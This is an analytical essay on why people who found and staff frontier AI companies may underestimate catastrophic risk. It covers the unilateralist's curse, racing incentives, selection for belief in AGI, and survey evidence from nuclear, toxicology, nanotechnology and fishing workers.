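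Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from Australia. The country had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm." Rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

The curse can arise even if people tend to be too pessimistic, as an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out. As long as some people occasionally err far enough toward optimism, adding more judges raises the chance that one of them will act. Up to a point, this might help by offsetting the group's excessive caution.

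People who act alone have also done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of deferring to one's peers might have stopped him, but reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse usefully counteracted their caution. Neither point settles whether a particular field today has too much caution or too little.

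### What other people's inaction reveals

The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula but argues that rational people would not follow the third step. If anyone else goes ahead, the initiative happens regardless, so one person's decision matters only if everyone else holds back. A rational person should therefore ask how good the initiative is likely to be given that nobody else wants to do it.

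Suppose five people are considering a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who gets a good signal and considers nothing else will think the project has a 70 percent chance of being good. But if the other four would have acted on good signals and none has, all four must have gotten bad ones. The good signal cancels one bad signal, leaving three. The odds that the project is good are then (0.3/0.7)³, or about 0.08 to 1. That is a probability of about 7 percent, so the person should hold back.

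But the other four can reason the same way. If they would all hold back whatever their signals were, the person learns nothing from their inaction, so the person's estimate returns to 70 percent and the person should act.

The essay's solution is for people to act on a good signal only some of the time. In equilibrium, they act with a probability that makes acting and holding back look equally attractive. For five people whose signals are 70 percent accurate, that probability is about 42 percent. The table compares this with other ways of deciding.

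| How the five people decide | Bad project goes ahead | Good project doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on a good signal | 83% | 0.2% |
| Everyone acts on 42% of good signals | 49% | 18% |
| One person decides for all | 30% | 30% |
| Majority vote | 16% | 16% |

As the number of people grows, the chance that a bad project goes ahead levels off at about 47 percent if they are rational, but approaches 100 percent if they simply follow their signals. Rationality therefore limits the curse, but it is a poor substitute for coordination. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the five rational people do slightly worse than if they let one of them decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate that option with a rule that the tallest person decides.

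Bostrom and colleagues observed that rational people would be more cautious. In one version of their model, two people should each act only if their own estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. They doubted that real people could work this out. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful, citing a study of federal auctions in which firms bid impressively rationally. But the M.B.A. students overpaid for the jars, and the managers in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* did not correct for their mistakes either. Firms that bid regularly can learn from their losses, but founders of frontier AI companies have little chance to learn this way because hardly anyone founds several.

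The calculation also requires people to see one another as equally good judges. The agents in Van den Steen's model don't, because they start from different priors and each thinks the others' priors are worse. A founder who thinks this way can know that a hundred capable people refused to build AI and still conclude that they were all mistaken.

### How well the models fit AI companies

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that the unilateralist's curse may apply to superintelligence, with the least cautious developer determining the outcome. It cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. If all 72 judged independently, the formula would make a moderately harmful launch almost certain, but very few of them could afford to train a frontier model, so five or ten is probably more realistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts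 labs, universities, nations and open-source communities together as AI developers, but cautions that one model of incentives may not fit them all.

AI companies' judgments are not independent either. Their leaders read much of the same research and have often worked together. If half of the variance in each judge's error is common to all, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58 to 41 percent with five judges, and from 82 to 54 percent with ten. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16 percent regardless of the number of judges.

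A founder also can't build frontier AI entirely alone, since it takes investors, chips and a government that permits it. This makes AI a less pure case than releasing rabbits. But a founder needs only enough investors to pay for the work, not a majority of them, and the investors who agree may also be the most optimistic of those asked.

Several AI companies build at once, and a second company can add to the danger. In the model, a second person acting changes nothing, because the initiative happens as soon as one person acts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes how, when one developer speeds up, its competitors are under pressure to do the same, which leaves less room for safety. The most optimistic company can therefore change what the others do even if their views of the risk stay the same.

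The model also assumes that the initiative is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. Many AI founders believe that AI is safer in their hands than in a rival's. Tan calls the resulting incentive to race a "saviour premium." It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the founder's estimates of their own chance of building safe AI and the rival's. Suppose a founder thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as winning would be good, and puts the chance of success without catastrophe at 80 percent for their own company and 75 percent for the rival. The premium is then five times the value of winning. This founder's reason to race grows with how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

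Tan attributes this reasoning to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Each may sincerely believe that his company is the safest, but at most one of them can be right. Van den Steen's mechanism would produce this pattern, because each founder chooses the approach to safety that he rates most highly. Tan describes the effect as a form of the unilateralist's curse, though the curse as Bostrom and colleagues describe it can arise without rivalry.

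Founders watch one another. The first founder to consider building AGI might have learned something from everyone else's inaction, but one who enters now sees several companies already building it and might take their activity as evidence that informed people think the project is worthwhile. That evidence is weak if those companies are building mainly because they fear being second. People who considered it and refused are harder to see, and an outsider can't easily distinguish them from people who lacked the money or the skill.

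The case of physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how a mistaken belief about rivals can overcome restraint. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, so he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

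A company has to decide again each time it trains a more capable model. If five judges formed new, independent opinions each time, the chance that at least one would approve a harmful project would rise from 58 percent for one decision to 93 percent over three. But the same people tend to make each decision and carry their errors from one to the next, so the increase should be smaller.

Repetition also gives companies a chance to learn, at least from harms that appear gradually and leave time to stop. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) gives a reason to expect less learning than one might hope, because people who credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on luck learn less from either. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, also by Van den Steen, finds that people's overconfidence in the precision of their estimates tends to grow as they get more data. A company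 that has released many harmless models may therefore become too sure about the next one, although a better record also justifies some added confidence.

**They have private motives.** People may go ahead with a project they think is somewhat harmful because it brings them money or status. Suppose that in the example above, private rewards make up for half a standard deviation of harm. Each judge then goes ahead with probability 0.31 instead of 0.16, and at least one of five does with probability 0.84 instead of 0.58. But those who go ahead overestimate the project by an average of only 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 before. Private motives therefore make a harmful project more likely to go ahead, but they also make the decision to go ahead weaker evidence that the builders have misjudged the risk. A high risk tolerance has much the same effect.

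*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose whether to race toward superintelligence, and argues that a moratorium can be in their own interest once the potential harm from a catastrophe outweighs the expected benefit of racing. It uses a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. But if countries form their own estimates, the one with the lowest estimate may still think that racing is in its interest.

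### When the optimists know more

Optimists may also be right. Suppose ten engineers have tested a system thoroughly and correctly put its risk at 1 percent, while ninety people who have only read about it guess 20 percent. If everyone would accept a risk of up to 5 percent, only the engineers go ahead. Selection then produces a group that is far more optimistic than the average candidate and whose estimate is correct.

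A refusal should worry an entrant more when the person who refused is better informed. In the five-person example, someone with a good signal should lower their estimate from 70 to 7 percent if four equally well-informed people got bad signals. If the other four are right only 55 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to 51 percent. If they are guessing, it should stay at 70 percent.

An expert needs a large advantage to dismiss several independent refusals. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time should lower their confidence in their own view to 23 percent when four people who are each right 70 percent of the time independently disagree. If the four relied on the same source, their refusals would count for less.

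Smith and Winkler's result applies to people who take their estimates at face value. Someone who knows that their estimates tend to be too extreme can move them toward the average before choosing, and should then not expect disappointment. But that correction ignores what other people know. The 70 percent in the five-person example already allows for the signal's unreliability, and taking four refusals into account still lowers it to 7 percent.

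Selection leads to error if the people who join AI projects don't allow for mistakes in their own estimates, or if they ignore relevant information held by people who decline to join. AI builders know much more about the systems than most people do, but their expertise may give them less of an advantage in judging whether people could control a far more capable model than it does in training one.

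## Believing that AGI is possible as a condition of entry

Founding a company to build AGI makes little sense to someone who thinks AGI is impossible or centuries away. Founders and early employees therefore tend to share one kind of optimism, the belief that people can build AGI fairly soon. Critics of the labs worry about a different kind, the belief that building AGI will go well. A person can hold either belief without the other, for example by expecting AGI within ten years and also expecting it to kill everyone.

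The literature on AI forecasts uses "optimistic" for any early date, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In that usage, a prediction that AGI will wipe out humanity in 2030 is more optimistic than a prediction that it will greatly benefit humanity in 2080.

### A gap of two decades

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made an early attempt to measure selection for the first belief. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) applies the argument about hopeful experts to AGI research. Researchers who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers will tend to expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

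For *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts used public predictions of human-level AI collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It sorted the forecasters into groups and worked out when each forecaster seemed to think such AI would more likely than not exist. In predictions made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. It was 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but those two groups had only twelve people in total. About 85 percent of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did.

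The main groups were small too, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. Grace calls the sorting quick and imprecise, and notes that people who volunteer predictions tend to give earlier dates than people in more random surveys.

AI Impacts thinks selection could explain up to the whole gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of other researchers. It thinks most of the resulting error would be in the AGI researchers' forecasts, because that group was much smaller. If ten researchers out of a hundred leave to work on AGI because they expect it early, the average forecast of the other ninety changes only a little.

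But the gap could also have come from expertise, if AGI researchers saw progress before others did, or from people's common tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Grace considered whether the spread of dates could distinguish these explanations. Overconfidence might shorten all the AGI researchers' predicted waits by the same fraction. Selection would make their dates resemble the earliest part of the other researchers' range, while expertise might narrow their range or rule out certain dates. In practice, all three explanations would produce similar graphs, and all roughly fit the data.

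A survey from the same period found a smaller gap. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled several groups in 2012 and 2013 about AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50 percent chance of such AI was 2040 among participants in two AGI conferences and 2050 among a group of the most-cited AI authors. The mean dates, which a few very distant answers can pull upward, were almost the same, at 2073 and 2072.

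Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shortened a great deal since 2006. Müller and Bostrom report that at a conference that year marking fifty years of AI research, only 23 of 123 people thought machines might simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years. Another 50 answered "never". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger change on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions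 do.

The AGI researchers in the old dataset had also given a median of 2033. Adding two decades to correct for selection would have moved their forecasts further from what forecasters now expect. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, 80,000 Hours concedes that the leaders of AI companies are "obviously selected to be bullish on AI", but adds that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Selection and expertise can coexist, since people who were right about AI early on had the most reason to enter the field.

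Sarma and colleagues still list selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys. They also cite an analysis of a limited set of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were writing. Selection could help produce that pattern, because people who expect AGI within their working lives have the most reason to study it and make predictions about it.

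### How the filter can raise concern

Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to fear extinction from it, and little reason to join a company trying to build it. If people join only when they believe AGI is possible, many of those least worried about extinction will stay out.

Let q be the probability a person assigns to AGI arriving in the next few decades, and c the probability they assign to catastrophe if it does. Leaving aside disasters from less capable AI, their risk estimate is

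p = q × c

A researcher who puts c at 50 percent and q at 1 percent has a risk estimate of 0.5 percent. One who puts c at 10 percent and q at 90 percent has a risk estimate of 9 percent. The second researcher thinks AGI would be much safer, but their risk estimate is 18 times as high.

The founder's model from earlier took it for granted that the project would succeed in building AGI. If it might fail, the gamble happens only with probability q, and entry pays if

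q[(1 − c)B − cL] + w ≥ o

Suppose a founder has to give up a career worth more to them than the private rewards of developing AGI. Weighing the value of a good outcome against the loss from a catastrophe, they think AGI would be worth ten times that sacrifice. They will go ahead only if they put the chance of AGI at 10 percent or more.

High pay can reverse the filter. If someone thinks AGI would do net harm ten times as large as the job's financial advantage, they will join only if they put the chance of AGI at 10 percent or less, because they can then take the money without expecting to do much damage. The requirement to believe in AGI should therefore be strictest when working on it means a financial or professional sacrifice. A company that pays very well can also attract people who think its stated goal is a fantasy.

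Where the requirement does hold, it works against the selection described in the previous two sections. Only people with a high q want to build AGI, which raises the entrants' average risk estimate. Among them, those with a low c are more likely to go ahead, which lowers it.

Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 put q at 90 percent and 800 put it at 2 percent. In both groups, half put c at 10 percent and half at 40 percent. Suppose that researchers try to build AGI if they expect it and put c at 25 percent or below, and otherwise stay out. Then 100 people enter, each with a risk estimate (q times c) of 9 percent. The average for all 1,000 is 4.9 percent, so a survey would show that the builders rate the risk nearly twice as high as the field does. It would not show separately the 100 people who expect AGI but refuse to build it, whose risk estimate is 36 percent.

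In this example, a fifth of researchers expect AGI, close to the proportion at the 2006 conference who thought human-level machines might arrive within fifty years. The table shows what happens as the belief spreads.

| Share of researchers who expect AGI | Average risk estimate, all researchers | Entrants | People who expect AGI but decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 9% | 36% |
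| 90% | 20.3% | 9% | 36% |

The builders go from more worried than the average researcher to less worried once about 39 percent of the field expects AGI, even though their own estimate of the risk never changes. Repeated surveys could therefore make the labs look increasingly complacent when the only change is that more of the field believes AGI is possible.

### Fear and enthusiasm among people who expect AGI

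The example assumes that people who expect AGI are as likely as skeptics to think it would be dangerous. In reality, the two groups may differ on this, perhaps because a hopeful temperament leads people to expect both that AGI will come soon and that it will go well.

A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers suggests that those who believe in AGI are both more fearful and more enthusiastic about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, 5 percent of believers named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of non-believers. Hype was the main worry for 10 percent of non-believers and 2 percent of believers. But believers were also much more likely to think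 that AI development should go as fast as possible. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) adds that they were more likely to see more benefits than risks overall.

These figures don't show how high anyone's risk estimate was. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent might still worry most about job losses. The survey also didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so someone who expects it in 200 years could have agreed that it is inevitable.

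The claim that AGI is inevitable is stronger than the claim that it is possible. A person who thinks AGI will arrive whatever anyone does has less reason to believe that refusing to work on it would make a difference. This might explain some of the believers' enthusiasm for speed. If so, belief in AGI could make people more worried about it while removing one of their reasons for staying out.

Müller and Bostrom's poll comes closer to measuring c, because respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point before estimating its long-run effect on humanity. Participants in the AGI conferences gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24 percent, three times the 8 percent that the most-cited authors gave. They gave an "extremely good" outcome 28 percent, compared with the most-cited authors' 20 percent. In total, the conference participants put 52 percent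 of their probability on these two extremes, while the most-cited authors put 28 percent there.

Everyone had to assume that human-level AI would exist, so doubts about whether it is possible can't directly explain this difference. A likely reason is that the conference participants had higher expectations of how far AI would advance beyond human level. Their median estimate was a 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level, compared with 50 percent among the most-cited authors.

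Another possible explanation is that Müller and Bostrom hosted the AGI conferences themselves, and one of the two was about the risks of AGI, so people who already worried about the subject had more reason to attend. Participants in a separate conference that Müller organized on the philosophy of AI put the chance of catastrophe at 18 percent, even though many of them were critical of claims that progress would be easy. An interest in the arguments about risk may affect these estimates as much as expecting AGI soon does. The poll also can't show what people who went on to build AI believed, because attending a conference is not the same as joining a company.

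### Whom to compare builders with

80,000 Hours turns from company leaders to AI researchers in general to reduce selection bias in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. This makes sense for forecasting dates because the wider field includes people whose doubts kept them out of AGI work. It works badly for estimating risk, since many researchers give low estimates only because they don't expect AGI. Including them can hide a large difference in risk estimates between the people who build AGI and those who refuse to.

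Comparing industry with academia doesn't solve this, because most AI companies are not trying to build AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. The industry respondents agreed slightly less than the academics that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, with average ratings of 2.29 and 2.40.

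Frontier AI developers should be compared with people who also expect AGI but decline to build it. The easiest to find are safety researchers outside the labs. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave an average of 1.86 to the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for industry. They gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while the other two groups averaged above 3. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship program, but the research group Epoch AI describes a similar combination of views. It characterizes one set of forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and think the consequences might be horrible, and says this is fairly common in the AI safety community.

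Safety researchers usually chose their work because they were worried, so comparing builders only with them would make the builders seem calmer than they are. A fairer comparison would also include people who expect AGI and could have joined a lab but work on something else, whether because of the danger or because they prefer medical imaging or university life.

Both groups would need to answer the same question about c, with the same definition of AGI and the same assumed arrival date. Researchers who think AGI is impossible could answer too, but many would be guessing about something they have never taken seriously. In the example with 1,000 researchers, the builders would answer 10 percent and the people who expect AGI but decline to work on it would answer 40 percent, regardless of how many of their colleagues expected AGI.

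## How practitioners judge the risks of their own hazardous fields

People who work with a hazard usually rate it as less dangerous than the public does, a pattern researchers have found among nuclear experts, toxicologists and, sometimes, nanotechnologists. On its own, this is weak evidence of self-selection because specialists also know more, and the pattern itself may not be reliable. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits associated with risk ratings.

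Comparisons within a profession avoid much of this problem. A chemical company's toxicologist and a university's toxicologist have similar training, so any disagreement between them is less likely to come from ignorance. An affiliation gap is a difference in risk judgments between experts in the same field who work for different kinds of employer.

### Nuclear power

In 1991 the psychologists Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg reported that 236 employees of two Swedish nuclear power plants rated the radiation risks of their jobs as about average compared with other risks. Employees who knew less about radiation felt more at risk, but employees' general anxiety was unrelated to how risky they thought the work was. This suggests that knowledge explains more of the workers' calm than temperament does, although people who are comfortable with radiation may also be more willing to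 learn about it.

*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* reports a survey that asked 428 employees of a nuclear plant the same questions earlier surveys had asked the public and industrial workers. The employees rated nuclear plants as safer than the public did and thought a serious accident was less likely. Those who thought an accident was more likely felt less committed to their employer. If less committed people are quicker to quit, a plant's staff will grow more optimistic over time even if the plant ignores applicants' views when hiring. But the employees were surveyed only once, so it's also possible that those who were already unhappy came to see the plant as dangerous. Neither study of plant workers shows what people believed before they took the job, but a study of Swedish school students gives some evidence about this.

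In *Radiation risk perception* (2014), 332 experts who regularly work around radiation saw less risk in nuclear waste and nuclear accidents than 1,020 lay people did, but more in medical X-rays and natural radiation. *The perception gap* (2012), from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the same pattern and includes radon, a natural radioactive gas, among the sources that worry experts more.

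Medical scans and radon give most people a far larger dose than nuclear power plants do, so the experts' ratings partly reflect real knowledge. If the field had simply attracted people who are relaxed about radiation, they should have been relaxed about X-rays too. But more of these experts probably earn their living from reactors than from radon, and the same pattern would appear if they underrated only the hazards their jobs depend on.

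### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things, and much of their evidence comes from animals. Deciding whether a chemical that causes tumors in mice is also dangerous to people takes judgment, which can be influenced by things other than the evidence. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. They found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did, a difference they called "affiliation bias."

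Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, ran a similar survey in Canada, where 150 of the 490 members of the national toxicology society replied. They compared how many toxicologists in each country agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. The table shows the results.

| Employer | United States | Canada |
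|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22% | 42% |
| University | 49% | 58% |
| Government | 53% | 56% |

The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so a gap as large as the one between industry and universities would arise by chance about one time in nine even if employers made no difference. But the gap is in the same direction as the larger American one. In *Evaluating chemical risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997) surveyed 312 British toxicologists and also found that those in industry had more favorable attitudes toward chemicals than those in universities.

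The industry toxicologists trusted animal research in general about as much as other toxicologists did. In Canada, 68 percent of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 72 percent in universities and 68 percent in government. When the statement specified that a study had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 percentage points in industry but by only 12 or 13 in the other two groups. Similarly, industry toxicologists in the American survey were somewhat more confident than others in animal tests, except when a test gave evidence of cancer, which is the result a chemical company has most reason to doubt.

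The industry toxicologists' view may be the more accurate one if animal studies overestimate the risk to humans, as many British toxicologists seemed to believe. Slovic and colleagues also caution that the Canadian groups differed in more than their employers. Those in industry had done more product testing and worked more with human subjects, while the academics had spent more time on research.

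Toxicologists also have general attitudes to risk that extend beyond chemicals. In Canada, toxicologists who saw a high risk in nuclear power also tended to see a high risk in chemical pollution (correlation 0.50) and even in street drugs (0.32). These attitudes were also linked to technical judgments. When respondents assessed the results of four cancer studies of an unnamed chemical in rats and mice, those who saw a high risk in nuclear power tended to find stronger evidence that the chemical caused cancer. Only eight respondents agreed with the official expert panel on all four studies.

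The self-selection argument holds only if people differ in this way before they choose an employer. The Canadian survey shows that trained specialists differ, but it can't show when the differences began.

### Promoters and protectors

Sjöberg distinguished experts who promote a technology, such as reactor designers, from experts who protect people from a hazard, such as doctors who campaign against smoking. On this account, promoters should tend to rate a risk lower than the public does, but protectors may rate it higher.

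The distinction helps to explain an odd result in *Politics and scientific expertise*, a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of New Mexico. Respondents in universities and in state or local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than those in private laboratories, consulting firms or federal organizations, regardless of their field of research.

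Federal scientists therefore resembled those in private laboratories, while government toxicologists in the other surveys resembled academics. A likely reason is that the federal government had developed nuclear power and was looking for somewhere to put the waste, whereas many government toxicologists work for regulators. An employer's goals for the technology may matter more than whether the employer makes a profit. If so, a government laboratory trying to build AGI might show the same gap as a company.

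Nanotechnology lets researchers compare developers with safety scientists who have similar employers. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 404 US and Canadian experts. Some developed nanomaterials, some studied their effects on health and the environment, and some worked for government agencies, mostly as regulators. More than 80 percent of both the developers and the safety scientists worked in universities.

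| Opinion of nanotechnology | Developers | Safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits greatly or somewhat outweigh risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |

The developers were the most optimistic and the least likely to be undecided. But the groups largely agreed about which of 14 uses of nanomaterials were riskier, and differed mainly in how high they rated the risk overall.

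These differences between groups accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in how risky people thought nanomaterials were. After Beaudrie and colleagues adjusted for demographic traits, discipline and employer, the differences were no longer detectable. The best predictor was how much risk a person saw in ten other technologies, including vaccines, pesticides and nuclear power.

Adjusting for discipline doesn't rule out selection. It would hide any selection that happened when people chose what to study, since 85 percent of the developers were purely physical scientists, compared with 14 percent of the safety scientists. The 4 percent figure is still a reason not to infer a person's views from their job. Selection could be stronger among company founders, but this sample was mostly academics and government staff.

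Optimistic developers can also be careful workers. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* found that developers and safety scientists shared the same standards for laboratory safety. But the developers played down the risks and showed affection for their materials, while the safety scientists emphasized how unpredictable the materials were. An AI company's careful daily practice is therefore weak evidence that its staff take the larger danger seriously.

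### When specialists worry more

In 2007, nanotechnologists worried more than the American public that nanotechnology might cause new pollution and harm human health. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared the answers of 1,015 US adults and 363 highly cited nanotechnology scientists and engineers to identically worded questions. Twenty percent of the scientists were concerned about pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public, and more than 30 percent were concerned about health, compared with 20 percent of the public (Occupational Health & Safety, *Nanotechnology Survey*, 2007).

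The public worried more than the scientists about the other five dangers in the survey, such as job losses, an arms race and the loss of privacy. The scientists also expected more benefits. They were optimistic overall, except about the dangers their colleagues were discussing. Scheufele and colleagues explain that scientists and officials had been debating the lack of safety research, but the media had given the debate little attention.

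In a Swiss study, *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 lay people and 46 experts about 20 applications of nanotechnology and found the more familiar pattern, with lay people rating the risks higher. The experts were chosen for convenience, so they may not have been typical. The questions also differed from those in the American study, which asked about broad consequences such as pollution rather than particular applications.

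These results show that the gap between specialists and the public depends partly on what the public has heard. The American scientists seemed worried compared with people who knew little about nanotechnology, but the same views might have seemed complacent if the public had been alarmed. Publicity about AI risk could likewise make AI builders seem complacent, even if their views didn't change.

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives another reason why the people closest to a technology may not be the most confident in it. His best-known example is the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The people who produced the knowledge about accuracy were often less sure of it than those who only relied on it. The greatest doubts came from opponents, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, who wanted the money spent elsewhere. The title refers to a graph of uncertainty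 against distance from the research, where the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

If AI companies follow this pattern, the researchers who test models are likely to be less certain of the results than the executives, product managers and investors who rely on those results. A survey of a company's researchers could therefore find plenty of doubt even if its decision-makers have little.

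The trough describes certainty rather than optimism, since a researcher who distrusts a safety test might think the real danger is larger or smaller than the test suggests. It also has exceptions. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modelers, found that they were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the flaws in their models, and that producers and users were hard to tell apart. The two groups also overlap in AI, where many researchers use the models they help to build.

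### Bearing a risk and imposing one

Commercial fishermen, like AI developers, would themselves be harmed by the disasters they risk, yet many misjudge the danger. *Perceptions of occupational risk by US commercial fishermen* (Davis, 2012) draws on answers from 233 captains whose boats researchers boarded at sea off Maine. Fishing is one of the deadliest jobs in the United States, but the captains consistently underrated its danger. Most thought the risks did not apply to their own activities, much as each AI founder may think the danger comes mainly from other companies.

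Captains who smoked or didn't wear seat belts were more likely to underrate the danger of fishing. Davis treats these habits as signs of a taste for risk. If that is right, people with low risk estimates also tend to have high risk tolerance, and an occupation that selects for one will also select for the other. But people may smoke or skip seat belts because they underrate those dangers too, in which case the habits reflect low risk estimates rather than a taste for risk.

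Captains from fishing families also underrated the danger more than other captains did. Many of them probably grew up expecting to fish, so upbringing may explain their optimism better than career choice does. Another possible explanation is that denial helps people do the job. *Occupational risks, safety and masculinity* (Power) quotes Pollnac and colleagues, who argue that New England fishermen reduce their stress by denying or trivializing the danger, which lets them make a living from fishing. All the fishermen interviewed for *Understanding the Risk Perception of Commercial Fishermen* (Bly, 2018) knew that their work was very risky, but a fisherman can know this and still believe that his own boat is safe.

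Fishermen differ from AI developers in who else faces the danger and who receives the reward. *The effect of the 7R allele at the DRD4 locus on risk* describes Guet Ndar, a village in Senegal where fishing accidents killed about 4 percent of the male population over twenty years. The currents that make the water dangerous also bring fish, and fishermen there earn significantly more than other men. A fisherman who learns that the danger is greater than he thought can look for safer work, although he may have few alternatives. If enough fishermen do this, boat owners have to pay more or make the work safer.

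A catastrophe from AI would affect about eight billion people. A company with 5,000 employees employs less than a millionth of them, and the rest receive no wage for the risk and can't refuse it by changing jobs. Even if a fisherman and an AI founder accept the same chance of their own death, the founder is also deciding for everyone else. A fishing captain does this on a small scale, since his mistakes can drown his crew. No labor market makes the founder pay more as the danger to outsiders grows.

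Scientists disagree about whether it is acceptable to impose risks on others. Among the Canadian toxicologists, 33 percent agreed that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent, and 55 percent disagreed. Those who saw more risk in general were slightly more likely to disagree (correlation 0.20). In *Politics and scientific expertise*, life scientists saw the greatest nuclear risks and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Willingness to impose such risks also varied by employer.

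When people with different affiliations judge a risk differently, they may differ in risk tolerance as well as in their estimates of the risk. For AI, asking people whether they would impose a risk on others is a better measure of the relevant tolerance than asking whether they smoke or climb mountains, because someone who freely risks their own life might still refuse to risk a stranger's.

### Which of these features AI shares

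Technical staff at frontier AI companies have much in common with the more optimistic groups in these surveys. Most of them develop the technology instead of protecting people from it, and their employers gain if others believe it is safe. The staff come mainly from computer science, mathematics and physics, while the scientists who saw the most nuclear risk were in the life sciences. Most are men, and in the toxicology surveys women tended to see more risk than men did.

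Like toxicologists, AI developers rely on indirect evidence. They can't test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so they test current models and try to infer how later ones will behave. The toxicology surveys suggest looking for an affiliation gap in how researchers judge these tests. Company researchers might trust reassuring results as much as outside researchers do, but be quicker to call a test unrealistic when a model does something alarming.

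The lack of feedback is worse in AI than in the other fields. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give invalid probabilities when they lack background data or don't find out whether their judgments were right. Nuclear engineers have had few serious accidents to learn from, and a cancer may appear decades after exposure to a chemical. AI developers can learn from smaller failures, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no one would be left to learn from it if it did. Without feedback, a field's initial bias is harder to correct, whether that bias is optimistic or pessimistic.

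In other respects, AI builders should be more worried than their counterparts elsewhere. The nanotechnology experts who thought the risks were new and uncertain also saw more risk overall, and developers were the least likely to think the risks were new and uncertain. Many people trying to build AGI expect it to be unlike any earlier technology, which makes it harder for them to assume that familiar safety methods will be enough.

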